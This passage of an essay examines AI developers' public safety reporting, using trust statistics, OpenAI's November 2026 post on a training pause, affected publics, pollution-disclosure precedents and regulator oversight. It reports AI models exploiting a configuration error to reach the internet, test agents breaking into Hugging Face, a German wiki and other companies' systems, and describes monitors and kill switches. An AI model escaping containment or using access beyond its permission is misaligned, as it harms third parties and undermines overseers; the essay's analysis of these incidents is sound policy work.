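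### Why the developer's actions count as evidence

Premise 2 sets a higher standard for developers than most passengers set for airlines, because a developer's safety record is weaker evidence of care. Most passengers trust an airline because its planes rarely crash, and never read its maintenance logs. Airlines fly so often that a careless one soon builds up a bad record. Developers release only a few major models a year, and the worst outcomes would be rare even at a reckless company.

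If each model release carried an independent 26% chance of catastrophe, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of ten releases without one (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, then, ten clean releases alone cannot rule out a risk of about one in four per release, just as a long record of good results did not rule out fraud for Madoff's clients.

Information about the developer's conduct fills some of that gap. Two companies could have equally dangerous models and identical records, even though one looked for the danger, found it and blocked it, while the other never looked and has so far been lucky. Only an account of what each company did would distinguish them.

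Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot watch a training run or sit in on a decision to delay. Victims and whistleblowers sometimes reveal some of what happened. Even professional evaluators depend on the developer for access. For example, the four organisations that OpenAI has engaged to assess its work use its model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

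### A prediction and a justification

Supporters of public reporting often fail to distinguish two claims. One is a prediction that people will trust developers more if developers publish. The other is a justification that people are entitled to publication because it lets them trust developers as much as is warranted, which may be more or less than they do now. The legislators' phrase about public trust benefiting from information could mean either. OpenAI's remark, quoted by ITPro, that public reports from independent assessors "can give people a clearer view" of how companies manage risk is closer to the justification.

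An example shows how much trust can differ from trustworthiness. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to trust two developers, one careful and one careless. A correct judgement means trusting the careful developer or refusing to trust the careless one, so the group can make up to 200 correct judgements.

| | Trust the careful developer | Trust the careless developer | Total trust | Correct judgements |
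|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 60 | 60 | 120 | 100 |
| After candid reports | 65 | 20 | 85 | 145 |
| After glossy reports | 80 | 80 | 160 | 100 |

Contrary to the prediction, candid reports reduce total trust by almost a third, but people make 45 more correct judgements. Glossy reports greatly increase trust but don't help people tell the companies apart.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes an October 2026 post in which OpenAI said it had left open a few outbound connections from its training systems, for purposes such as logging, and set AI agents to attack them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one. A reader could reasonably have less trust in OpenAI's ability to contain its models after learning this, but more trust in its honesty.

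People can also trust an institution they know little about. *Mapping trust relationships in organ donation and transplantation* cites a representative survey in Spain in which most respondents trusted the organ donation system and considered it transparent, although most did not know that Spain presumes consent unless a person opts out. The paper warns that greater public knowledge of morally difficult practices may increase doubt. The Spanish system may well deserve this trust, but these respondents could hardly have based it on how the system works. If the only aim were to keep trust high, the survey would be a reason to disclose less.

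O'Neill noticed the same problem on a larger scale. Institutions had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability to raise trust, but polls generally showed trust falling. She argued that in some cases the public was reacting rightly to real malpractice or incompetence, while in others the new systems produced evidence that ordinary people could not use. The prediction that accountability raises trust fails in both cases, but the justification for accountability fails only where people could not use the evidence.

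The justification for public reporting would fail if reports from careful and careless companies looked the same to every reader, or if reading them made people's judgments worse. Experiments can measure whether disclosure lowers average trust, but a finding that it does would not refute the justification.

### Reading OpenAI's November 2026 post

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is a good report to try the tests on because it covers both a particular event, a pause in training, and a standing procedure for safety reviews. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Under the review procedure, a model has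 to pass one review before employees can use it outside the research environment and another before its public release.

It is fair to judge the post by how well it informs the public, because OpenAI said in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, that it wanted to inform the general public, among others, about models that behave in ways it did not intend.

The post is accessible, since anyone can read it free on OpenAI's website and news outlets in several countries summarised it. The words "pausing internal training" link to a further page, but readers who want a full account of the pause have to piece it together from several posts and news reports.

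A patient reader can understand much of it. OpenAI explains "monitorability" by saying that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Fewer readers will follow the passage on "network and cloud perimeters". "Limited internet access" is plain English but vague. A company report from September, described in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), is much clearer. It explains that the model, while trying to complete a search task, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the model sent 18 more questions.

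The account of the pause is also usable, because it contains dates, a cause and a remedy. A journalist could ask Google or Anthropic whether it too trains its strongest models without live internet access, and how quickly it can stop one. OpenAI says it can do so within 35 seconds of the instruction. The account of the reviews is less usable. OpenAI writes that at each stage it evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but it does not say what it would accept as sufficient.

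Outsiders can assess the pause because OpenAI had already published a rule. In August OpenAI wrote that if its monitors flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary of the November post, gives the September timings. Monitors caught the model within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, staff overran the limit by about two hours.

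According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI presents the episode in the November post as an example of monitoring that caught a breach. Monitoring did catch it, but in an earlier account, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company said that the automatic stop it had expected never happened, and that this caused confusion over whether the run was supposed to stop. The 35-second figure would not have fixed that, since the time is measured only from when someone or something gives the instruction to stop. OpenAI's statement that its system now pauses the work automatically when a model reaches the internet is more relevant, but outsiders have to take it on trust until they can see a test or another incident.

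The reviews are harder to assess. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" review the decisions, and that a board committee may oversee them. It also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time. This is the best sign that the standards can change a commercial decision, although OpenAI does not say there which standard caused the delay. Readers can look for test results in OpenAI's system cards, but those results cannot provide certainty. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December, acknowledges that the company cannot test a model in every possible situation and has to rely on proxies.

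The term "safety case", which OpenAI lists among its new processes, needs similar care. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, it means a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of those industries. In the September incident, according to Business Standard, OpenAI's safety case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, although the monitoring worked.

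Readers also depend on OpenAI's choice of which incidents to disclose. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, but if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to EconoTimes. In the week of the post, California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. Whether or not the state can prove that number, readers cannot learn from one well-described incident how many others there were.

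A careful reader might therefore trust OpenAI to notice when a model in training reaches the internet, but only provisionally, because the evidence is a single case that the company reported itself. She has less reason to trust its staff to stop the model promptly, given what happened in September, and almost no basis for judging how strict the release reviews are.

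## Who the affected publics are and how a report can reach them

The argument for public reporting starts from the premise that people exposed to serious risks have a claim to evidence about whoever creates those risks. For a chemical plant, these people are fairly easy to identify because most of them live nearby. The risks of advanced generative AI can reach people anywhere, including many who have never used it.

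### Who counts as affected

An affected public consists of people who bear the risks of a developer's models, whether or not they use them. Being affected by a decision does not always give people a claim to influence it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband matters greatly to her four suitors, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, answers this example with a narrower rule: people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. The rule covers companies as well as governments, but not private choices such as marriage. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a further limit for states, counting only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and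 capacity to take. Applied to a developer, the two rules cover people whom its own decisions could foreseeably harm, badly or often.

A woman who has never used a chatbot could lose her savings when criminals use one to break into her bank. The harm is serious, and it is foreseeable because developers test their models for hacking ability. She clearly counts as a member of an affected public, although nobody could have identified her in advance.

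A child is also a member of the affected public if someone uses a model to turn her photograph into an abuse image. She can't be expected to read a safety report, so someone has to read it for her. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the philosopher Robert Goodin says that when people cannot act for themselves, we appoint guardians to represent them, usually people close to them who are likely to know and care about their interests. For the child, that could be a parent or a child-protection charity.

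An illustrator who loses commissions to generated pictures is a harder case. Her loss may be serious, but people often lose business to new competitors without anyone owing them an explanation. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments for global democracy don't specify what is wrong with being affected. The illustrator's claim is stronger if the developer trained its model on her pictures without asking, because she can then point to something the developer did to her. She needs an account of the training data, which a report about weapons and hacking won't give her.

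A town beside a data centre may have to live with noise and heavy demand for water and electricity. These effects come from the building, whatever the models inside it do, so the town is a borderline case under the definition. Under Hultin Rosenberg's limit, the developer owes the town an account if it chose the site and the cooling system. If it only rents computing power from a company that made those choices, most of the duty belongs to that company.

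People in a country where a developer has no office can have as strong a claim to its reporting as anyone. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, cybersecurity teams and other developers. The people using those SIM cards had more at stake than any of these readers, and a confidential report to governments would be of little use to people whose own government might be watching them.

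### The case for owing them an account

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin starts from the democratic idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and points out a difficulty with it. Who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who takes part. A town choosing a site for a power station, for example, cannot know whom the station will affect until it has chosen. Goodin concludes that everyone who might be affected by any possible decision should be included. He accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere" (quoted in Fung).

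When a developer decides which dangers to test for, it also decides which people will have some protection from future harm. Those it overlooks can object only after the harm is done.

Sharing a report with everyone is much easier than sharing power through a world government, which few people want. An extra reader takes nothing away from other readers, whereas an extra voter dilutes everyone else's vote. Goodin argued that giving unaffected people a vote would do no harm, because people who vote on their interests would vote at random when they had none at stake. That assumption about voters is doubtful, but the case for making a report public does not depend on it.

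*Defining the demos* objects that democracy is about people acting together, and that not everyone with interests can act. It favors limiting what a group may do to outsiders over giving every outsider a vote. This may be right about votes, but limits on developers protect people only if developers respect them. The people at risk therefore still have reason to want evidence that developers do so.

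Legislators have already accepted a similar duty for pollution. For most of the twentieth century, American companies reported risks to officials, and ordinary citizens seldom saw the information. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) write in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that most of it made "a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals". From the 1960s, unions and citizens' groups demanded a "right to know" about hazards at work and near their homes. After a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The Act required manufacturers to disclose every year how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory released into the air, water and land.

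The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that most European countries have joined, gives members of the public a right to environmental information held by public authorities. People who ask for it do not have to explain why they want it. In an emergency, authorities must immediately give people who may be affected any information that could help them protect themselves.

These laws show that a duty to inform exposed people is workable and that many governments have accepted it. They support extending the duty to AI developers less strongly, because the Convention mainly binds public authorities and the American law covers substances that a factory can weigh.

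### If everyone is affected

If nearly everyone is affected, a developer might fairly ask whom its report should address. A report written for everyone could easily become long without suiting any of its readers.

Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest starting with the reader and the decision they have to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that drafts guidance for companies, and Allison-Hope advises it. They argue that investors need to know about a company's finances, while civil society groups need to know how it affects people, and that no single report will satisfy everyone. They borrow a test from financial reporting, in which information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision.

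The same test can be applied to the five cases above.

| Affected people | A decision they may face | Information that would help | Who could read it for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | Whether to demand better protection from their bank | Whether criminals got past the safeguards, and what the developer changed | Consumer groups, security researchers |
| Children and parents | Where to report an image | What the model blocks, and how quickly the developer acts on complaints | Charities, schools |
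| Artists | Whether to license their work, object or sue | What the developer used for training | Unions, lawyers |
| A town beside a data centre | Whether to oppose an expansion | Expected noise and use of water and electricity | Local newspapers, councils |
| Phone owners under surveillance | Whether to change how they communicate | What misuse the developer found, where, and whether it has stopped | Digital-rights groups |

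The objection is therefore a good argument against a single all-purpose report, but developers still have the duty. A developer can identify the main kinds of harm it might cause and write for the people likely to suffer them, even if it cannot name every one of those people.

Current guidance only partly addresses affected publics. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published for testing, includes a chart of who uses which kinds of report. It has columns for investors, regulators, business customers, insurers, safety researchers, and "stakeholders" such as civil society and labour groups, but no separate column for people who have been harmed. The chart rates incident reports as a primary source for regulators and insurers but gives them the lowest of three ratings for civil society and labour, although harmed people would probably want to read these reports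 most. The draft does recommend that companies describe which affected communities they consulted, what they heard and how it changed their strategy.

Organisations tend to report to whoever has power over them. Fung describes a study in which leaders of international aid organisations agreed they should be accountable to the people they serve. When asked whom they actually answered to, they mainly named their donors and boards.

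### How a report has effects when few people read it

People may be owed evidence even if publishing it changes nothing, but they have more reason to care about a report that affects what companies do. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it. The 2004 version of their research sets out the steps: a law makes a company publish something new, some people find it useful and change what they do, and the company notices and changes its own behaviour in response. If any step fails, the report achieves little.

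*From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes a simple example, Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. Since 1997 restaurants have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade as they are deciding where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

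Most people affected by AI are not choosing between developers, so they are more like the borrowers in another American scheme than like diners. Since 1975 banks have had to publish information on their mortgage lending, and this information now includes borrowers' race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Borrowers did not need to study the figures themselves, because campaign groups used them to build cases against particular banks and negotiate better terms, and regulators considered them when banks wanted to merge. Fung and colleagues judged the scheme highly effective at widening access to mortgages.

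The campaign groups acted as intermediaries, reading reports on behalf of others. The public needs intermediaries for AI reports too, because hardly any parent or bank customer would read all the material that a review can involve. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for a 2026 review of how 13 providers document the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

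Intermediaries can also mislead readers. Fung and colleagues warn that a local environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, which could lead people to leave their homes unnecessarily. Having several groups work from the same public evidence protects readers better, because the groups can correct each other.

Fung and colleagues studied eight American schemes and rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two, including hospital report cards, ineffective. Few patients knew about the report cards, and patients often had little choice of hospital. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a larger study of eighteen policies, found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

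### Evidence from the Toxics Release Inventory

The closest precedent for making companies report risks to their neighbours is the Toxics Release Inventory, the public database created under the 1986 Act. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined the first release of the data, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in June 1989, and found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day of the release, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that companies whose shares fell sharply went on to reduce their emissions.

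According to Fung and colleagues, some manufacturers promised to cut releases drastically nearly a year before anyone could read the first figures, apparently because they expected bad publicity. By the EPA's count, reported releases fell by about 43% over the first eleven years.

It is less clear how much pollution actually fell. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with measurements from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor measurements. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many large sets of measurements in which about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately. Reporting may have improved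 later, at least for lead, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) argue in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

Even accurate figures could encourage companies to make the wrong changes. The inventory measured chemicals in pounds, but a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Journalists published lists of the "worst polluters" by weight, which gave managers a reason to prioritize reducing weight over reducing danger. Some companies switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more toxic.

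Researchers disagree about whether residents used the data. Fung and colleagues cite research that found no apparent effect on house prices, and conclude that the main users were legislators, regulators, lobbyists and environmental groups. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland explain that in 1998 the EPA told several heavily polluting industries to start reporting, and that it published their data in 2000. This later change allowed a better test because many of the plants had been polluting for years, so a sudden change in residents' behaviour would probably be a response to the information. Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution after receiving additional data from the inventory.

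The inventory is good evidence that publication can put pressure on companies, and weaker evidence that it makes people safer. The comparison with AI also fails in several ways. Developers have no common unit of measurement like the pound. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for methods other than disclosure when there is no agreed measure or when officials cannot explain a risk clearly. Both problems apply to the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. Partnership on AI acknowledges that measures of AI's effects are at an early stage and that many of the effects are unsuited to numerical measurement.

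The EPA could also place a monitor near a factory. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure how often people misuse a model, because the conversations are private and the developer holds the records. Factories release chemicals all year, so readers can follow a trend, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen once or never.

The comparison works better for common harms such as fraud and abuse images, because developers can count blocked requests and banned accounts. Even then, a rising count could mean either more misuse or better detection.

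### What it takes to reach a community

A PDF on a company's website is accessible, but the people it concerns may not be able to understand or use it. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* gives practical advice on avoiding this. The Tech Coalition is an association of technology companies, funded by its members, that works against the sexual exploitation of children online. It points out that child-safety reports often have a broader audience than the technical documents published with a model. Companies should therefore define technical terms simply and link to more detail for readers who want it. They should also leave out anything that offenders could exploit.

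Plain language affects who can use a report. Research cited by Fung and colleagues found that American workers understood only about 60% of the information in the safety sheets for chemicals they handled. Older people, new immigrants and people with less education found nutrition labels harder to use. Badly written reports can therefore leave out the people who have the fewest other ways to protect themselves.

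Translation raises the same concern, although the Tech Coalition's guidance does not mention it. A phone owner in Mali may need a report in French or Bambara. She also needs to know about harms where she lives. It would help her to know what kinds of surveillance the developer found in her country and whether it tests its safeguards in the languages people speak there. She would learn very little from a worldwide total of banned accounts.

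Readers also need context to interpret the numbers in a report. The Tech Coalition recommends that companies report how much abuse material they found and acted on, how many accounts they acted against, and how many reports they made to outside authorities. It also encourages them to separate cases produced by their own red-teaming from those involving real users. Otherwise, a company that tested its model thoroughly could appear to have more offenders among its customers than it does.

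Readers can also misinterpret test results. Suppose one company tries 10,000 times to get prohibited material from its model and succeeds 200 times, while another tries 50 times and succeeds once. Both models have a failure rate of 2%, but the first company has learned far more about its model's weaknesses. A headline comparing 200 failures with one would make that company look worse because it tested more. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures, and advises readers to ask how a company tested and what it fixed.

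Finally, people need a way to respond to a report. A contact point like the one California requires is of limited use if nobody has to reply. Partnership on AI recommends that companies disclose how people can complain and how the company provides a remedy. For the parents of a child shown in an abuse image, this information is probably more urgent than anything else in the report.

Listening to readers can also change what goes into a report. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. Participants voted on pairs of statements and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote the five most popular. The categories of oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger, which suggests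 that people wanted to know how the risks would be managed as well as what they were.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results, and it met six of the participants. They asked for more accessible information about how AI systems work. The exercise covered only one country and did not focus on people who had already suffered harm, but a developer could do something similar with parents or bank customers before writing its next report. It could then publish what they asked, what it changed as a result, and which requests it refused and why.

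## Whether a trusted regulator could stand in for the public

Most parents and bank customers would rather leave a developer's safety reports to someone whose job is to read them. If a competent regulator read the reports and acted on them, the public might not need reports of its own. That would refute the third premise of the argument for public reporting, that reports sent only to regulators do not give people at risk the evidence they are entitled to.

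### The case for leaving it to officials

A regulator can hire specialists who know when a test result is weak. It can demand documents a company would prefer to withhold, as the EU's AI Office now can, and order the company to fix any problems they reveal. It can also read material nobody should publish, such as the questions in a test of whether a model can help make a bioweapon. A bank customer can do none of this, even with a long report.

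Air travel is the usual example of a regulator standing in for the public. Hardly any passengers read an aircraft's safety file before boarding, and most would learn nothing from it if they did. They rely on inspectors who can understand it and can ground the aircraft. Similarly, a patient who can't interpret a scan can learn from a radiologist that she is ill. On this view, an official's decision to allow or stop a model is itself evidence, and the public can learn from a confidential report through that decision.

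Delegation is also fairer in one respect. If people have to judge developers for themselves, those with the least time and education will do it worst, whereas a good inspector protects everyone equally.

But passengers can trust inspectors without seeing the safety file partly because so much else about aviation safety is public. Aviation authorities publish the rules that aircraft must meet, and investigators publish reports on crashes. When regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, any passenger could see that the earlier checks had failed and that regulators were now acting.

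### Knowles and Richards on public trust

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, explain in detail how delegation could work for AI. They begin with how people encounter it. AI is built into other products and used in decisions that other people make, so members of the public are mostly "subject to AI" rather than users of it. They often do not know they have encountered it, and they cannot take their business elsewhere. A company can therefore lose the public's trust without losing customers, and market pressure will not correct its behaviour.

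The usual model of trust does not fit the public. In the version based on the work of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, someone judges another party's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept a risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public has difficulty at every stage. People lack the expertise to judge one AI system, let alone all those that affect them. They may not understand the risks well enough to decide whether to accept them, and they have no real choice anyway.

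People deal with similar problems elsewhere by trusting a system instead of judging each of its members. Knowles and Richards therefore ask what would make people trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules AI companies must follow and the means of enforcing them. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say such a system needs signs that people can recognise, as a white coat marks a doctor. It also needs norms, which people believe in when they see violators punished, and officials with enough power to make companies comply, with checks on those officials.

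Under Knowles and Richards's proposal, developers would record in a standard form how they built and tested a system, and expert auditors from outside the company would use the record to decide whether the system was acceptable. These decisions would gradually build up a set of precedents, like case law. Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could use the documents to make decisions. They think that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public could even damage trust, by implying that people are supposed to check the system themselves. In their view, people need to know that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine AI and the authority to enforce a decision about it.

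Knowles and Richards call for a "visibly functioning" regulatory system, which concedes a good deal to supporters of public reporting, because people need some way to find out whether the system works. Knowles and Richards want companies and officials to acknowledge publicly when they find a harmful AI system and withdraw it, and they list "brushing untrustworthy AI under the carpet" among the habits that erode trust. They also think the public should be able to scrutinise AI and challenge it in court. Their argument therefore supports letting companies and auditors keep some files confidential, but not the rules, failures or penalties.

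The paper is theoretical. Knowles and Richards believe that people distrust AI because they sense that nobody is properly in charge of it, but do not test this against other explanations. They also wrote before ChatGPT was released. Many people now choose to use a chatbot and can stop, though the account still fits the bank customer who has never used one.

A more serious difficulty is that a regulator could win trust it does not deserve by awarding certificates and announcing a few prosecutions, even if it was ineffective. Knowles and Richards answer that organisations become more trustworthy when they have to earn trust, but this is plausible only if the public can tell whether enforcement is real.

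### What an approval proves

Suppose developers submit 100 models to a regulator, and 10 of them are dangerous. The table compares three hypothetical regulators. The careful one catches nearly all the dangerous models and blocks one safe model. The lenient one approves everything. The arbitrary one blocks 10 models for reasons unrelated to danger, such as which companies the government dislikes.

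| Regulator | Models blocked | Dangerous models approved | Share of approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 (9 dangerous, 1 safe) | 1 | 1 in 90 |
| Lenient | 0 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Arbitrary | 10 (on average, 1 dangerous) | About 9 | About 1 in 10 |

Approval by the careful regulator is strong evidence that a model is safe, but approval by either of the others is not. A tenth of the models those two approve are dangerous, the same share as before review. All three would issue the same certificate, so the public could not tell from it whether the regulator had been careful.

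If people knew how many models each regulator had blocked, they could identify the lenient one. They still could not tell the careful regulator from the arbitrary one, because each blocked ten. They would need the reasons for the decisions, or a record of which approved models later caused harm, to do that. So an official's verdict can be evidence, as the regulator-first view holds, but only for people who have some indication of how reliable the official is.

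### Whom people trust

Americans seem to want both publication and a strong regulator. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk, so at least 69% supported both. The published answers on disclosure include no "unsure" category, which may inflate the support, and people can favour publication without intending to read what is published.

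Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Among all adults, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The question covered only one company, so it does not show how people compare the government with AI developers in general. The large undecided group suggests that most people had too little information to confidently delegate the judgement to anyone.

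A much larger survey, which the polling firm YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, covered institutions in general. Of the 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over who took part, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was only slightly higher for the federal government and international bodies, at 20% each, while 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in public opinion about AI, but it had little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on AI companies.

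These figures suggest that an official announcement that gave no reasons would reassure few Americans. Officials might reassure more people if independent experts could examine their decisions and say publicly whether they agreed. As Onora O'Neill's work on trust implies, the figures cannot show whether federal officials deserve more trust than they get.

Support for giving governments authority over AI varies between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. On average, people chose proposals that gave authority to governments about three percentage points more often than proposals that gave it to technology firms. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and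 South Africans had no clear preference. The proposals did not vary in how much information the public would receive, so the experiment cannot show whether people who prefer government regulation would accept it if it were conducted in secret.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI publicly revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and that one of them was unreleased.

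In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to the systems of three companies during tests. A day later, a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

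Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Nobody was hurt, so only the Act's category for deceptive models could apply, and they thought the required increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably would not have covered the incident either. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular, because officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions until they have the information a report would give them.

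The public learned of other incidents in equally haphazard ways. Anthropic found its three cases by going back through more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and that it would generally withhold their names to protect them. Newspapers identified the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission as among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

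In all these cases the news came from a victim, a developer or journalists, not a regulator. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is true, but while a company waits for a standard, it decides what everyone else finds out.

The German case shows why filing a report with a regulator is not enough. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed one but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and this one happened in the spring. Without the date, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI obeyed the rule or officials enforced it.

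Private notice did at least give officials something to pursue. Hardwareluxx cites a Euronews report that the Commission found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient and demanded more. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. One official says the Act can apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the European market.

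Officials with legal powers could also fill gaps that voluntary disclosure left. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate and publish a report. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Finding out whether managers ignored early warnings requires an investigator whom OpenAI cannot restrict in this way.

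Publicity brought in expertise that regulators lack. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers examined the public facts within days and asked many of the questions that any investigation would have to answer, such as how hard the models' restrictions had been to overcome and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. By contrast, the EU unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web.

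On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. One expert pointed out that smaller competitors would find these measures harder to afford. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wants an advantage over them, though the measures could still be worthwhile. Better monitoring would help developers notice incidents, but the public would learn of them only if the law also required someone to publish them.

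California's attorney general eventually took a more visible step when he sued OpenAI in November. The lawsuit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The case relies partly on the state's general law against unfair competition. If it goes to trial, people will be able to watch an official test the company's account against evidence, which is close to what Knowles and Richards had in mind.

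### A review with secret rules

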